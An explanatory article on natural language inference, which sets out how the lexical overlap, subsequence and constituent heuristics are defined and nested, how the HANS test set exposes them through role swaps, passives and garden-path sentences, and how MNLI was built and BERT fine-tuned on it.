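# Lexical Overlap, Subsequence and Constituent Heuristics in Natural Language Inference

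## What natural language inference is and how the three heuristics are defined

Natural language inference (NLI), or recognizing textual entailment, is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A system receives a premise, which it takes as true, and a hypothesis, and it outputs one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral if the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini organised the first public challenge on the task. In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), they argued that many applications need to judge whether one text entails another. For example, a question-answering program has to find a text that entails the answer, and a summary should leave out any sentence that its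 other sentences already entail.

An entailed hypothesis often repeats words from the premise, so a model can label many pairs correctly by checking for repeated words without using the sentences' meaning. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes three versions of this shortcut, the lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent heuristics. It also introduces a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which has 30,000 pairs made from templates. The heuristics lead to the wrong label on 15,000 of them. *UNMASK* (2026) still uses HANS. After ordinary training on the standard NLI corpus, the language model BERT scores 84.6% on that corpus and 52.4% on HANS, where guessing would score about 50%.

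### The labels, and what "entails" means

The standard corpus is MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, quote one short training pair for each label:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Finally she turned back to him. | She turned to him. | Entailment |
| You outwitted me. | You have never outwitted me. | Contradiction |
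| okay well i live in Carrollton | I have a house in Carrollton. | Neutral |

The neutral pair is neutral because people who live in a town may rent a flat there. Entailment also has a direction. "She turned to him" does not entail "Finally she turned back to him", because she may be turning to him for the first time.

In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation where the premise is true. NLI uses a looser standard. For the 2005 challenge, Dagan and his co-organisers counted a hypothesis as entailed if people would typically infer it from the text using common background knowledge, and they accepted inferences that were very probable but not certain. One of their texts mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The annotators marked this pair as entailment, although he could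 in theory have died of his wounds in 1994.

*Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) gives further cases where logical entailment differs from what readers infer. Any reader who knows some geography would infer "There are Algerians in France" from "There are Algerians in Paris", but the inference isn't logically valid, because Paris could have belonged to another country. "Most of the passengers survived" suggests that some died, because a writer who knew that all had survived would have written "all". Conversely, a self-contradictory premise logically entails everything, so a sentence that both affirms and denies that Oswego is New York's capital entails that El Paso is the capital of Texas, a conclusion no reader would draw.

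*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses the term "entailment by democracy" for definitions based on what typical readers would infer. It points out that most people, experts included, commit systematic fallacies, so these definitions can count fallacies as entailments. Korman and colleagues avoid this by revising the definition so that a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring it.

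Papers differ on how certain an entailed hypothesis must be. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) requires it to be "definitely correct" given the premise, while the labelling prompt in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) requires only that it be "most likely true". *Entailed Between the Lines* also separates explicit entailments, which follow from the words and grammar of the text, from implied ones, which need a further step such as world knowledge. The pairs that expose the three heuristics depend mostly on grammar and the meanings of small words like "if", so the disagreement over probable inferences affects them less than it affects the cardinal example.

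The line between neutral and contradiction is unclear for some HANS examples. The premise "The actor was helped by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" are strictly neutral, because the two may have helped each other. But McCoy and colleagues note that the premise suggests the actor did not help, which would make the pair a contradiction on a looser reading. HANS therefore merges neutral and contradiction into a single label, non-entailment.

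### How crowdworkers wrote MNLI

The collection method comes from an earlier corpus based on photo captions, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed each worker a caption without its photo and asked for one alternative caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", their sample answers were, in that order, "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

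The imagined photo solved a problem of reference by letting workers assume that both sentences describe the same scene. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Otherwise two boats may have sunk, and the pair is neutral.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, kept the method but replaced the captions with sentences from ten genres, including fiction, travel guides, government reports and telephone calls. For each premise, a worker wrote three hypotheses using only the premise and general knowledge: one "definitely correct", one that "might be correct" and one "definitely incorrect". The three labels were therefore equally common in the raw corpus. The 387 workers produced 433,000 pairs, of which 392,702 form the training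 set.

Four more workers labelled every pair in the development and test sets, which hold 20,000 pairs each, and the majority label among the five became the correct one. All five agreed on 58.2% of these pairs, and 1.8% had no majority label. Training pairs were not checked this way, so each has the label its author was writing for.

The instructions let the workers choose their own words and did not require them to write false or doubtful hypotheses made from the premise's words. Such pairs are rare in the training set. Williams and colleagues also parsed every sentence automatically and released the parses with the corpus, so anyone can look up how a premise divides into phrases.

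### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Most of the models in this line of work are pretrained on a large amount of text before they are trained on MNLI. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained BERT, the usual example, on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, replaced most of them with a blank, and trained the network to recover the originals from the context on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one passage followed another in the source. This pretraining used no entailment labels.

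Fine-tuning is further training of such a network on the labelled examples of one task. For NLI, it works as follows.

1. The program joins premise and hypothesis into one sequence, with a special marker at the front and a separator between the sentences.
2. The network converts every item in the sequence into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. Each vector depends on all the words of both sentences.
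3. A new output layer takes the vector *C* at the front marker and multiplies it by a table of weights *W*, with one row per label. The function softmax(*CW*ᵀ) turns the three resulting scores into three probabilities that sum to one.
4. The training loss is large when the correct label has a low probability. The program adjusts the weights to reduce it.

Only the output layer is new, with 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, but training also adjusts all 110 million weights of the pretrained network. Devlin and colleagues went through the training data three times in batches of 32 pairs, which makes about 36,800 adjustments for MNLI. The smaller BERT then correctly labelled 84.6% of test pairs from the genres it had trained on.

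The loss depends only on the label. If a simple property of a sentence pair predicts the label well across the training set, a model can lower the loss by relying on that property, just as it could by understanding the sentences.

### Parse trees and constituents

A parse tree shows how the words of a sentence group into phrases, and the phrases into larger phrases. Each group is a node of the tree. For "If the artist slept, the actor ran", the tree looks like this, with every node listed under the larger node that contains it:

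- whole sentence: *If the artist slept, the actor ran*
  - conditional clause: *If the artist slept*
    - conjunction: *If*
    - embedded clause: *the artist slept*
      - subject: *the artist*
      - verb: *slept*
  - main clause: *the actor ran*
    - subject: *the actor*
    - verb: *ran*

The two subjects split again into "the" and a noun. A node and everything under it make up a complete subtree, and the words in that subtree form a constituent. "The artist slept" is a constituent of this sentence, but "slept, the actor" is not, because "slept" belongs to the conditional clause and "the actor" to the main clause. The only node that contains all three words also contains the rest of the sentence.

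Some grammars have no separate node for the main clause and attach "the actor" and "ran" directly to the node for the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues treat the main clause as a constituent, and the tree above follows their analysis. Whether the constituent heuristic applies to a pair can therefore depend on the grammar the parser uses.

### The three definitions

The premise is a string of words *p*₁ … *p*ₙ and the hypothesis *H* is a string *h*₁ … *h*ₘ, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Each heuristic is a condition under which a model outputs "entailment". The examples come from McCoy and colleagues, and "entailment" is the wrong answer in all of them.

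| Heuristic | Output "entailment" if | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | every word *h*ⱼ equals some premise word *p*ᵢ | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | *H* is the unbroken stretch *p*ᵢ … *p*ₖ for some *i* ≤ *k* | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | some node in the premise's parse tree has exactly the words of *H* under it, in that order | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

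The lexical overlap condition ignores word order. It also ignores how many times each word occurs, so a word may occur once in the premise and twice in the hypothesis.

"Subsequence" has a narrower meaning here than in computer science, where a subsequence may skip items as long as it keeps their order. "She turned to him" is a subsequence of "Finally she turned back to him" in the computer science sense, but it does not meet the subsequence condition in the table because it skips "back". The condition requires an unbroken stretch of words, which computer scientists would call a substring.

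The conditions differ greatly in how many strings of words they allow. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" has seven words, six of them different. Those six can form 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 three-word strings, all of which meet the lexical overlap condition. Only five are unbroken stretches of the premise, and only two, "the artist slept" and "the actor ran", are constituents. Most of the 216 are gibberish, but "the artist ran" and "the actor slept" are ordinary sentences that meet only the lexical overlap condition. The premise entails none of these four sentences.

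### Why the heuristics are nested

McCoy and colleagues describe the three heuristics as a hierarchy, where the constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is itself a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic.

*Every constituent is an unbroken stretch.* The top node of the tree covers the whole sentence, *p*₁ … *p*ₙ, without a gap. If a node covers an unbroken stretch, the nodes directly under it divide that stretch into consecutive unbroken pieces, because they are ordered from left to right and each word belongs to exactly one of them. By induction from the top down, every node in the tree covers an unbroken stretch. So whenever *H* meets the constituent condition, it also meets the subsequence condition.

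If *H* is an unbroken stretch *p*ᵢ … *p*ₖ of the premise, then every word in *H* is also in the premise, so *H* meets the definition of lexical overlap.

Neither step works in reverse. "The actor danced" is an unbroken stretch of "The doctor near the actor danced", but the tree groups "the actor" with "near" inside the subject, so no node covers exactly "the actor danced". "The actor slept" uses only words from the conditional sentence but is not an unbroken stretch of it. The first step, from constituent to subsequence, also assumes a tree whose branches never cross, as in the parses that come with MNLI. It fails in some theories of grammar, which allow a phrase with a gap in it, such as "picked up" in "picked the book up".

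Because the heuristics are nested, when the constituent heuristic gives a wrong answer, the other two give the same wrong answer. A model that errs on "The artist slept" might be following any of the three. To separate the cases, McCoy and colleagues made sure that no hypothesis in the lexical overlap cases in HANS was also a contiguous subsequence of its premise, and that no hypothesis in the subsequence cases was also a constituent.

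### Pairs outside the heuristics

Each heuristic predicts "entailment" when its condition holds and makes no prediction otherwise. Predicting "non-entailment" whenever the hypothesis contains a word missing from the premise would be a separate heuristic, and an unreliable one. For example, "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "There are Algerians in France", although "France" does not appear in the premise.

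A pair that meets a heuristic's condition is a supporting example if its correct label is entailment and a contradicting example if its correct label is non-entailment. All other pairs are neither. Of the three MNLI hypotheses quoted earlier, only "She turned to him" consists entirely of words from its premise, and its pair supports the lexical overlap heuristic. "You have never outwitted me" adds "have" and "never", and "I have a house in Carrollton" adds "have", "a" and "house", so a model needs some other way to label those pairs. It may have learned a good one, so a model can be highly accurate on such pairs and still rely entirely on word overlap when every hypothesis word appears in the premise.

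## How the lexical overlap heuristic fails when words change roles

"The tiger punched the panther" and "The panther punched the tiger" contain the same words, but the attacker and the victim have swapped roles. Linguists call the participant who acts the "agent" and the one acted on the "patient". Denning, Guo and colleagues explain in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) that the subject of an active sentence is the agent and the object is the patient. In a passive sentence such as "The tiger was punched by the panther", the subject is the patient and the agent comes after "by". A reader needs both the order of the nouns and the type of construction to work out who did what to whom, but the lexical overlap heuristic uses neither.

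### One minimal pair in full

McCoy and colleagues begin with two premises that differ only in the positions of "judge" and "actor", and test both against the same hypothesis.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Entailment |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | Non-entailment |

In the first premise, the actor is the payer, and the hypothesis describes the same payment in the active voice. In the second, the judge is the payer, and the actor may never have paid anybody. Both premises contain every word in the hypothesis ("the", "actor", "paid" and "judge"), so the heuristic outputs "entailment" for both. This is correct for the first premise but wrong for the second.

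Every system that ignores word order has this problem. Such a system reduces a sentence to a bag of words, a list of its words with a count for each. The two premises have the same bag, with "the" twice and "actor", "by", "judge", "paid" and "was" once each.

Write *b*(*S*) for the bag of a sentence *S*. The output of an order-blind system can depend only on the two bags, so *f*(*P*, *H*) = *g*(*b*(*P*), *b*(*H*)) for some function *g*. For the two premises above, *b*(*P*₁) = *b*(*P*₂), and therefore

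*f*(*P*₁, *H*) = *g*(*b*(*P*₁), *b*(*H*)) = *g*(*b*(*P*₂), *b*(*H*)) = *f*(*P*₂, *H*).

The correct labels differ, so one of the two answers is wrong. Random guessing doesn't help, because a system that outputs "entailment" with probability *q* has to use the same *q* for both premises, and its expected accuracy on the two is (*q* + (1 − *q*))/2 = 1/2. More training data or a larger network can change *g*, but the two bags stay equal, so *g* still gives the same output for both premises.

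On ordinary text, a system that ignores word order can often infer roles from word meanings. In "The ball was kicked by the boy", an example from Denning and colleagues, only the boy could have kicked. "The chef was pushed by the painter" has no such clue, because either could push the other. To keep such clues out of HANS, McCoy and colleagues chose nouns that are plausible as both subjects and objects of the verbs. They avoided pairs like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", where the hypothesis is absurd on its own.

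BERT and large language models receive the position of every word, so the proof does not cover them. They can distinguish the two premises but may still give the roles little weight. Denning and colleagues examined the vectors that four pretrained models, including BERT and Llama 2, computed for 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author." They compared each sentence with its passive ("The author was saved by the lawyer"), which keeps the roles, and with a swapped version ("The author saved the lawyer"), which reverses them. People's similarity ratings reflected the roles, but the models' vectors reflected shared grammar. Some attention heads (components that combine information from different words) still tracked the roles independently of the grammar.

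### The five failing constructions and their counterparts

HANS has ten subcases for the lexical overlap heuristic, with 1,000 examples each. The heuristic is wrong on five subcases and right on the other five. In the templates below, N is a noun, V a verb and P a preposition such as "near" or "behind", and the arrow points from premise to hypothesis.

| Construction | Heuristic wrong (non-entailment) | Heuristic right (entailment) |
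|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The N₁ V the N₂ → The N₂ V the N₁ | none |
| Prepositional phrase | The N₁ P the N₂ V the N₃ → The N₃ V the N₂ | The N₁ P the N₂ V the N₃ → The N₁ V the N₃ |
| Relative clause | The N₁ V₁ the N₂ who the N₃ V₂ → The N₂ V₁ the N₃ | The N₁ that V₂ V₁ the N₂ → The N₁ V₁ the N₂ |
| Conjunction | The N₁ V the N₂ and the N₃ → The N₂ V the N₃ | The N₁ V the N₂ and the N₃ → The N₁ V the N₃ |
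| Passive | The N₁ were V by the N₂ → The N₁ V the N₂ | The N₁ were V by the N₂ → The N₂ V the N₁ |
| Untangling a relative clause | none | The N₁ who the N₂ V₁ V₂ the N₃ → The N₂ V₁ the N₁ |

Most rows cover several versions of a template. The program that generates the pairs, *templates.py*, has one version of the swap, two of the failing passive, four of the failing conjunction, six of the failing prepositional phrase and twelve of the failing relative clause.

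Swapping the subject and object of "The senators mentioned the artist" gives "The artist mentioned the senators", which the original sentence does not entail. The lexical overlap heuristic wrongly predicts entailment because both sentences use the same words. In an active English sentence with two full nouns, position alone shows which is the agent, so exchanging the nouns exchanges their roles. The example depends on the past tense, because "mentioned" has the same form after singular and plural subjects. In the present tense, "The senators mention the artist" would become "The artist mentions the senators", and the heuristic would not apply because "mentions" is not in the premise.

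The swap has no entailed counterpart among the lexical overlap cases, because the only arrangement of these words that keeps the roles is the premise itself, which is excluded as an unbroken stretch of the premise. A system that ignores word order could label every swap in HANS correctly by answering "non-entailment" whenever the premise and hypothesis have identical bags of words, because every entailed hypothesis in HANS drops at least one word. That rule would fail on a sentence paired with itself, but McCoy and colleagues used such pairs only as control questions for human annotators.

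In the prepositional phrase cases, a premise such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" entails "The judge saw the doctors" but not "The doctors saw the manager". The phrase "behind the manager" describes the judge, so the premise doesn't imply that the manager saw anyone or was seen. The three nouns allow six sentences of the form "The X saw the Y" with two different nouns, and the premise entails only one of them. The lexical overlap cases use three of the other five. Another, "The manager saw the doctors", appears word for word in the premise, so it falls under the subsequence heuristic. The remaining versions of the template attach the phrase to the object, as in "The judge saw the doctors behind the manager".

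A relative clause adds a second verb with its own agent and patient. In "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw", the banker is the patient of both verbs, since "who" stands for the banker inside the clause. The hypothesis "The banker called the tourists" does not follow, because it makes the banker the agent of "called" and the tourists, who come from the other clause, its patient. The two verbs and three nouns can make twelve sentences of the form "The X called the Y" or "The X saw the Y", but only "The actors called the banker" and "The tourists saw the banker" follow from the premise.

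The entailed pairs of this kind come in two subcases. In one, the hypothesis drops the relative clause and keeps the main event, so "The actors that danced encouraged the author" entails "The actors encouraged the author". In the other, the hypothesis states the event from the relative clause, so "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" entails "The judges saw the athlete". One of the twelve failing versions in the program mistakenly puts "the" twice before the last noun, which gives hypotheses like "The banker called the the tourists".

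**Conjunction.** Two nouns joined by "and" form a single phrase and have the same role. In "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists", the presidents and the tourists are both patients of "saw", so the sentence entails "The doctors saw the tourists". It does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists", where the presidents have become agents. Similarly, "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor", where the doctor has changed from an agent to a patient.

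The passive sentence "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", but "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers". The words that mark the passive, "were" and "by", appear only in the premise. The template also needs a verb whose past tense and past participle are the same, such as "help". With "see", the premise would contain "seen" and the hypothesis "saw", so the heuristic would make no prediction. *templates.py* leaves "saw" out of its list of passive verbs.

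Some passive premises contain enough information to identify the nouns' roles without word order. In "The senators were helped by the manager", "were" agrees only with the plural noun, so the senators must be the subject. A system that ignores word order still fails because it cannot distinguish the hypotheses "The senators helped the manager" and "The manager helped the senators", which contain the same words.

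### A shortcut that uses order but not grammar

Passives are the only failing construction in which the hypothesis keeps the premise's word order, apart from skipped words. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers", which only skips "were" and "by". It does entail "The managers helped the senators", which reverses the order of the nouns.

A simple rule could output "entailment" if the hypothesis words appear in the premise in the same order, with gaps allowed, and "non-entailment" otherwise. This rule doesn't use subjects, objects or clauses, but it is right on four of the five subcases where the heuristic fails, three of the entailed subcases, and two of the four versions of the untangling template. It is wrong on every passive. With equal numbers of examples per subcase, it is right on about 75% of the lexical overlap examples. A model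 that handles swaps well and passives badly may have learned something close to this rule, so success on swaps is weak evidence that a model identifies the roles.

### Reciprocal verbs

A sentence sometimes still entails the version with its subject and object swapped. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* that if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer. They generated swapped sentences as training data and labelled all of them as not entailed, so a few labels were wrong.

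"Meet" in this use is a reciprocal, or symmetrical, verb, and "marry" is another. *Empirical Study of Symmetrical Reasoning in Conversational Chatbots* (2024) calls a sentence symmetrical if every participant both performs and receives the action, so that switching the participants leaves the overall meaning unchanged. The lexical overlap heuristic gives the right answer on such swaps.

Grammar alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a sentence entails the version with its subject and object swapped. "The buyer met the seller" and "The buyer paid the seller" have the same structure, but only the first entails its swapped version. The verb isn't always enough either, since "The firm met the deadline" does not entail "The deadline met the firm". *Inferring symmetry in natural language* (2020) argues that judging symmetry takes both linguistic features and context. It also notes that the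 Stanford corpus, whose collection method MNLI inherited, has too few sentences with the relevant verbs.

The sixteen transitive verbs in the main list of HANS's *templates.py* include "recommended", "called", "helped", "advised" and "admired", and none of them is reciprocal. Leaving out reciprocal verbs makes the labels cleaner, but it also means HANS cannot detect a model that has learned to reject every swap, including the valid ones that reciprocal verbs allow.

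### Neutral or contradiction

Like the earlier example of the judge who helped the actor, most swapped pairs are strictly neutral, but the premise suggests that the reverse did not happen. Readers may also assume that the premise and hypothesis describe the same event, as the photo captions behind the Stanford corpus encouraged workers to do. Min and colleagues observe that "The detective followed the suspect" and "The suspect followed the detective" refer to different events. If there was only one chase, the two sentences conflict.

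The strength of this effect depends on the verb and the construction. Two politicians can support each other, but two people can hardly follow each other down the same street at the same time. The problem mainly concerns swaps and passives, where the hypothesis reverses the participants' roles in an event from the premise. By contrast, "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" doesn't indicate whether the presidents saw the tourists, so that pair is clearly neutral.

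Min and colleagues labelled their swapped sentences neutral. McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction into one label, non-entailment, because it was often unclear which applied. The heuristic predicts entailment, so it is wrong in either case. With the merged label, a model that answers "contradiction" for the sentences about the presidents and the tourists gets full credit, even though that answer is wrong under the three-label scheme.

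### Comparatives, a test outside HANS

The heuristic also fails on comparisons between two things, where the correct label is often indisputable. In *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) built a test set from premises of the form "X is more Y than Z", with three types of hypothesis and 14,670 pairs for each type.

| Type | Entailment | Contradiction |
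|---|---|---|
| Same | X is more Y than Z | Z is more Y than X |
| More-less | Z is less Y than X | X is less Y than Z |
| Not | Z is not more Y than X | X is not more Y than Z |

If the woman is more cheerful than the man, the man cannot be more cheerful than the woman, so the swap in the top row is a contradiction even in strict logic. The lexical overlap heuristic applies only to that row, because the hypotheses in the other rows contain "less" or "not", which do not occur in the premise.

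In every row, the two hypotheses contain the same words in a different order. The earlier proof varied the premise and kept the hypothesis fixed, but it also works when the premise is fixed and the hypothesis varies. An order-blind system must give both hypotheses the same answer, so it gets at most one of them right, and neither if it answers "neutral". On the HANS swaps, a system could succeed by answering "non-entailment" whenever the premise and hypothesis contained the same words. In the top row, that system would be wrong half the time, because one of the hypotheses repeats the premise word for word and is therefore entailed.

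Dasgupta and colleagues warn that beating a bag-of-words baseline does not prove that a model uses word order. Such baselines usually average the vectors of all the words in a sentence, which loses information about the individual words as well as their order. A model may do better only because it keeps more information about the individual words. They suggest instead measuring how differently a model treats the two rearranged hypotheses, since any difference must come from word order.

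McCoy and colleagues later used two sets of these comparisons to test whether training on HANS-like examples helps elsewhere. The comparisons use a construction and vocabulary that HANS lacks, and many are implausible. In one premise, a famous, arrogant cat "is not more nasty than" a dog that wears glasses and a white dress, and the hypothesis swaps the two animals. The "not" again makes the label doubtful. If the animals are equally nasty, both sentences are true, but if the dog is nastier, only the premise is. The strict label is therefore neutral, whereas without "not" it would be contradiction.

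## How the subsequence heuristic fails on adjacent words that do not form a unit

Deleting words from a sentence often leaves a weaker sentence that is still true. "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" entails "Tourists helped the lawyer", because angry tourists are tourists. The subsequence heuristic labels this pair correctly without using the meaning of "angry", since the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. The heuristic fails when the stretch combines words that belong to different parts of the premise. "The managers near the scientist resigned" ends with the words "the scientist resigned", but it means that the managers resigned.

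### Why deletion usually preserves truth

One phrase is more general than another if it applies to everything the other applies to. A position in a sentence is upward-entailing if replacing the phrase there with a more general one always produces a sentence that the original entails. Deleting an ordinary adjective makes a phrase more general, so in an upward-entailing position, the original sentence entails the shortened one.

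"No" and "few" reverse the direction of entailment. If no tourists helped the lawyer, then no angry tourists did. But if no angry tourists helped, some calm ones may still have. Linguists call such a position downward-entailing, because *S*(*B*) entails *S*(*A*) there. Adding an adjective in that position gives a valid inference, but deleting one does not. With "exactly two", neither inference is valid.

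| Longer sentence | Shorter sentence | Longer entails shorter | Shorter entails longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry tourists helped the lawyer. | Tourists helped the lawyer. | yes | no |
| No angry tourists helped the lawyer. | No tourists helped the lawyer. | no | yes |
| Few angry tourists helped the lawyer. | Few tourists helped the lawyer. | no | yes |
| Exactly two angry tourists helped the lawyer. | Exactly two tourists helped the lawyer. | no | no |

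The subsequence heuristic applies only to the first row, because the other three deletions remove a word from the middle of the sentence. But "no" and "few" also affect what comes after the verb, where a deletion can leave the remaining words in an unbroken sequence. "No tourists helped the lawyer in the office" does not entail "No tourists helped the lawyer", since tourists may have helped the lawyer somewhere else. Neither word appears in the subsequence templates that McCoy and colleagues list, so HANS does not test this kind of failure.

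Deleting some adjectives produces a sentence that the original does not entail, even in an upward-entailing position. Former senators are not senators, so "Former senators helped the lawyer" does not entail "Senators helped the lawyer".

### Five deletions that work

HANS has five subcases where the subsequence heuristic gives the right answer.

| Construction | Premise | Entailed hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
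| Conjunction | The actor and the professor mentioned the lawyer. | The professor mentioned the lawyer. |
| Adjective | Happy professors mentioned the lawyer. | Professors mentioned the lawyer. |
| Understood argument | The author read the book. | The author read. |
| Relative clause on object | The artists avoided the senators that thanked the tourists. | The artists avoided the senators. |
| Prepositional phrase on object | The authors supported the judges in front of the doctor. | The authors supported the judges. |

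None of these hypotheses is a constituent of its premise. For example, "The professor mentioned the lawyer" joins half of the subject to the verb and its object. A model that rejected every hypothesis that is not a constituent would therefore get all five of these subcases wrong. To solve the subsequence cases, a model has to check whether the verb in the hypothesis still has the subject and object it had in the premise.

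Two of the subcases also depend on the choice of verb. The conjunction example works because each person can mention the lawyer separately. If the actor and the professor lifted a piano together, it doesn't follow that the professor lifted it. The understood argument example works because "the author read" means that the author read something. Some other verbs change meaning without their object. McCoy and colleagues quote an MNLI training pair whose premise is that top Enron executives "were free to exercise their stock options" and whose hypothesis is "Top Enron executives were free to exercise." In the hypothesis, "exercise" means physical exercise. Similarly, "Anna dressed the baby" does not entail "Anna dressed", which means that she dressed herself.

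### The five failing constructions

The brackets in this table show which words belong together in the premise.

| Construction | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| NP/S | The managers [heard [the secretary resigned]]. | The managers heard the secretary. |
| Prepositional phrase on subject | [The managers [near the scientist]] resigned. | The scientist resigned. |
| Relative clause on subject | [The secretary [that admired the senator]] saw the actor. | The senator saw the actor. |
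| MV/RR | [The senators [paid in the office]] danced. | The senators paid in the office. |
| NP/Z | [Before the actors presented] [the professors advised the manager]. | The actors presented the professors. |

NP/S stands for "noun phrase or sentence", the two kinds of complement a verb like "heard" can take. In the premise, the managers heard that the secretary resigned, possibly from someone else. The hypothesis keeps only "the secretary" from the embedded sentence, so it means that the managers heard the secretary directly. If the premise included the optional "that" after "heard", the hypothesis would no longer be an unbroken stretch of the premise, and only the lexical overlap heuristic would apply.

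In the prepositional phrase example, "the scientist" is the subject of "resigned" in the hypothesis but not in the premise. Replacing "near" with "and" in the premise changes the correct label, because "The managers and the scientist resigned" does entail "The scientist resigned". The heuristic predicts entailment for both premises.

A relative clause on the subject can place another noun right before the main verb. In "The secretary who admired the senator saw the actor", "the senator" stands right before "saw" but is the object of "admired". The subsequence heuristic wrongly predicts that this premise entails "The senator saw the actor", although the premise leaves open whether the senator saw anyone.

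MV/RR stands for "main verb or reduced relative". A reduced relative clause leaves out words such as "who were", so the premise means that the senators who were paid in the office danced. In the hypothesis, the main verb is "paid" instead of "danced", so the senators pay money instead of receiving it. Like the passives in the lexical overlap cases, this template needs a verb whose past tense and past participle are the same.

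As a string of words, the MV/RR hypothesis is also a constituent of the premise, because it matches the premise's whole subject. McCoy and colleagues still class it as a subsequence case, presumably because those words are a noun phrase in the premise and a sentence in the hypothesis.

NP/Z stands for "noun phrase or zero", meaning that the verb can take an object or do without one. In the premise, "presented" has no object and "the professors" is the subject of "advised", but in the hypothesis "the professors" is the object of "presented". A comma after "presented" would make the premise's structure clear to a reader, but the heuristic ignores punctuation and would still predict entailment.

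### The pilot study on NP/S sentences

In *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, McCoy and Linzen (2018) tested models on the NP/S construction before they and Pavlick built HANS. They conjectured that untrained annotators would rarely write such a hypothesis when asked for a sentence that contradicts the premise. If so, models would see few if any of these pairs in training, and ordinary test scores would not reveal the problem.

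A model might also fail because it has never seen a verb used in a particular way. To rule this out, McCoy and Linzen built each premise from material in the MNLI training set. For example, one training sentence has the Knights as the subject of "believed", another has "the story" as its object, and a third contains the clause "the story was awful". Combined, these give the premise "The Knights believed the story was awful" and the non-entailed hypothesis "The Knights believed the story." For HANS, McCoy and colleagues similarly used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in every relevant construction.

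McCoy and Linzen generated 200 sentence pairs with the verbs "heard", "believed", "felt" and "claimed", and three crowdworkers annotated each pair. They kept the 88 pairs that two workers agreed made sense and were not entailments. They then tested five neural networks that process a sentence in both directions, four pretrained on different tasks and one with a random-weight encoder. All five learned to assign entailment labels from MNLI.

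| Pretraining task | Accuracy on MNLI | Accuracy on NP/S pairs | Accuracy on NP/S pairs without negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference on MNLI | 75% | 8% | 1% |
| Labelling words with grammatical categories | 67% | 17% | 3% |
| Generating images from captions | 61% | 24% | 3% |
| Language modelling | 72% | 6% | 0% |
| None | 73% | 3% | 1% |

The model with the highest NP/S score had the lowest score on MNLI. Most of the correct answers came from premises with a negation word that the hypothesis lacked. One such pair has the premise "They heard the tapes are of no importance" and the hypothesis "They heard the tapes". The "no" is irrelevant to whether they heard the tapes, but a negation that appears only in the premise often goes with contradiction in MNLI, so a model could get the pair right from that pattern. When McCoy and Linzen removed the negation words, every model scored 3% or less.

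The pilot had no entailed pairs for comparison, so a model that always answered "neutral" would have scored 100%. It also could not show which heuristic the models followed, because every NP/S hypothesis meets the lexical overlap condition too. The results show only that the five models nearly always accepted these hypotheses once the negation was removed.

### People misread some of these sentences too

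The NP/S, MV/RR and NP/Z premises are garden-path sentences, in which a reader is likely to settle first on a wrong structure that a later word rules out. In the NP/Z example, "the professors" looks like the object of "presented" until the reader reaches "advised", which needs a subject.

*Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues, 2001) tested whether readers give up the first reading once they reach that word. Students at Michigan State University read NP/Z sentences and answered a yes-or-no question about the first clause. McCoy and colleagues cite one example from this work, "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic". Some participants answered "yes" when asked whether Jerry played the violin, although the sentence doesn't say what he played.

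A reader may understand the grammar of "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods" and still answer "yes" when asked whether Bill hunted the deer, because they guess that he was hunting that deer. Christianson and colleagues therefore compared each garden-path sentence with a control that prompts a similar guess but does not mislead the reader about its structure. They also used verbs like "dress", which make this guess unlikely when they have no object.

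| Garden-path sentence | Wrong "yes" | Control | Wrong "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 28.6% | "the pheasant" added after "hunted" | 10.7% |
| While Anna dressed the baby that was small and cute spit up on the bed. | 65.6% | main clause moved to the front | 12.5% |
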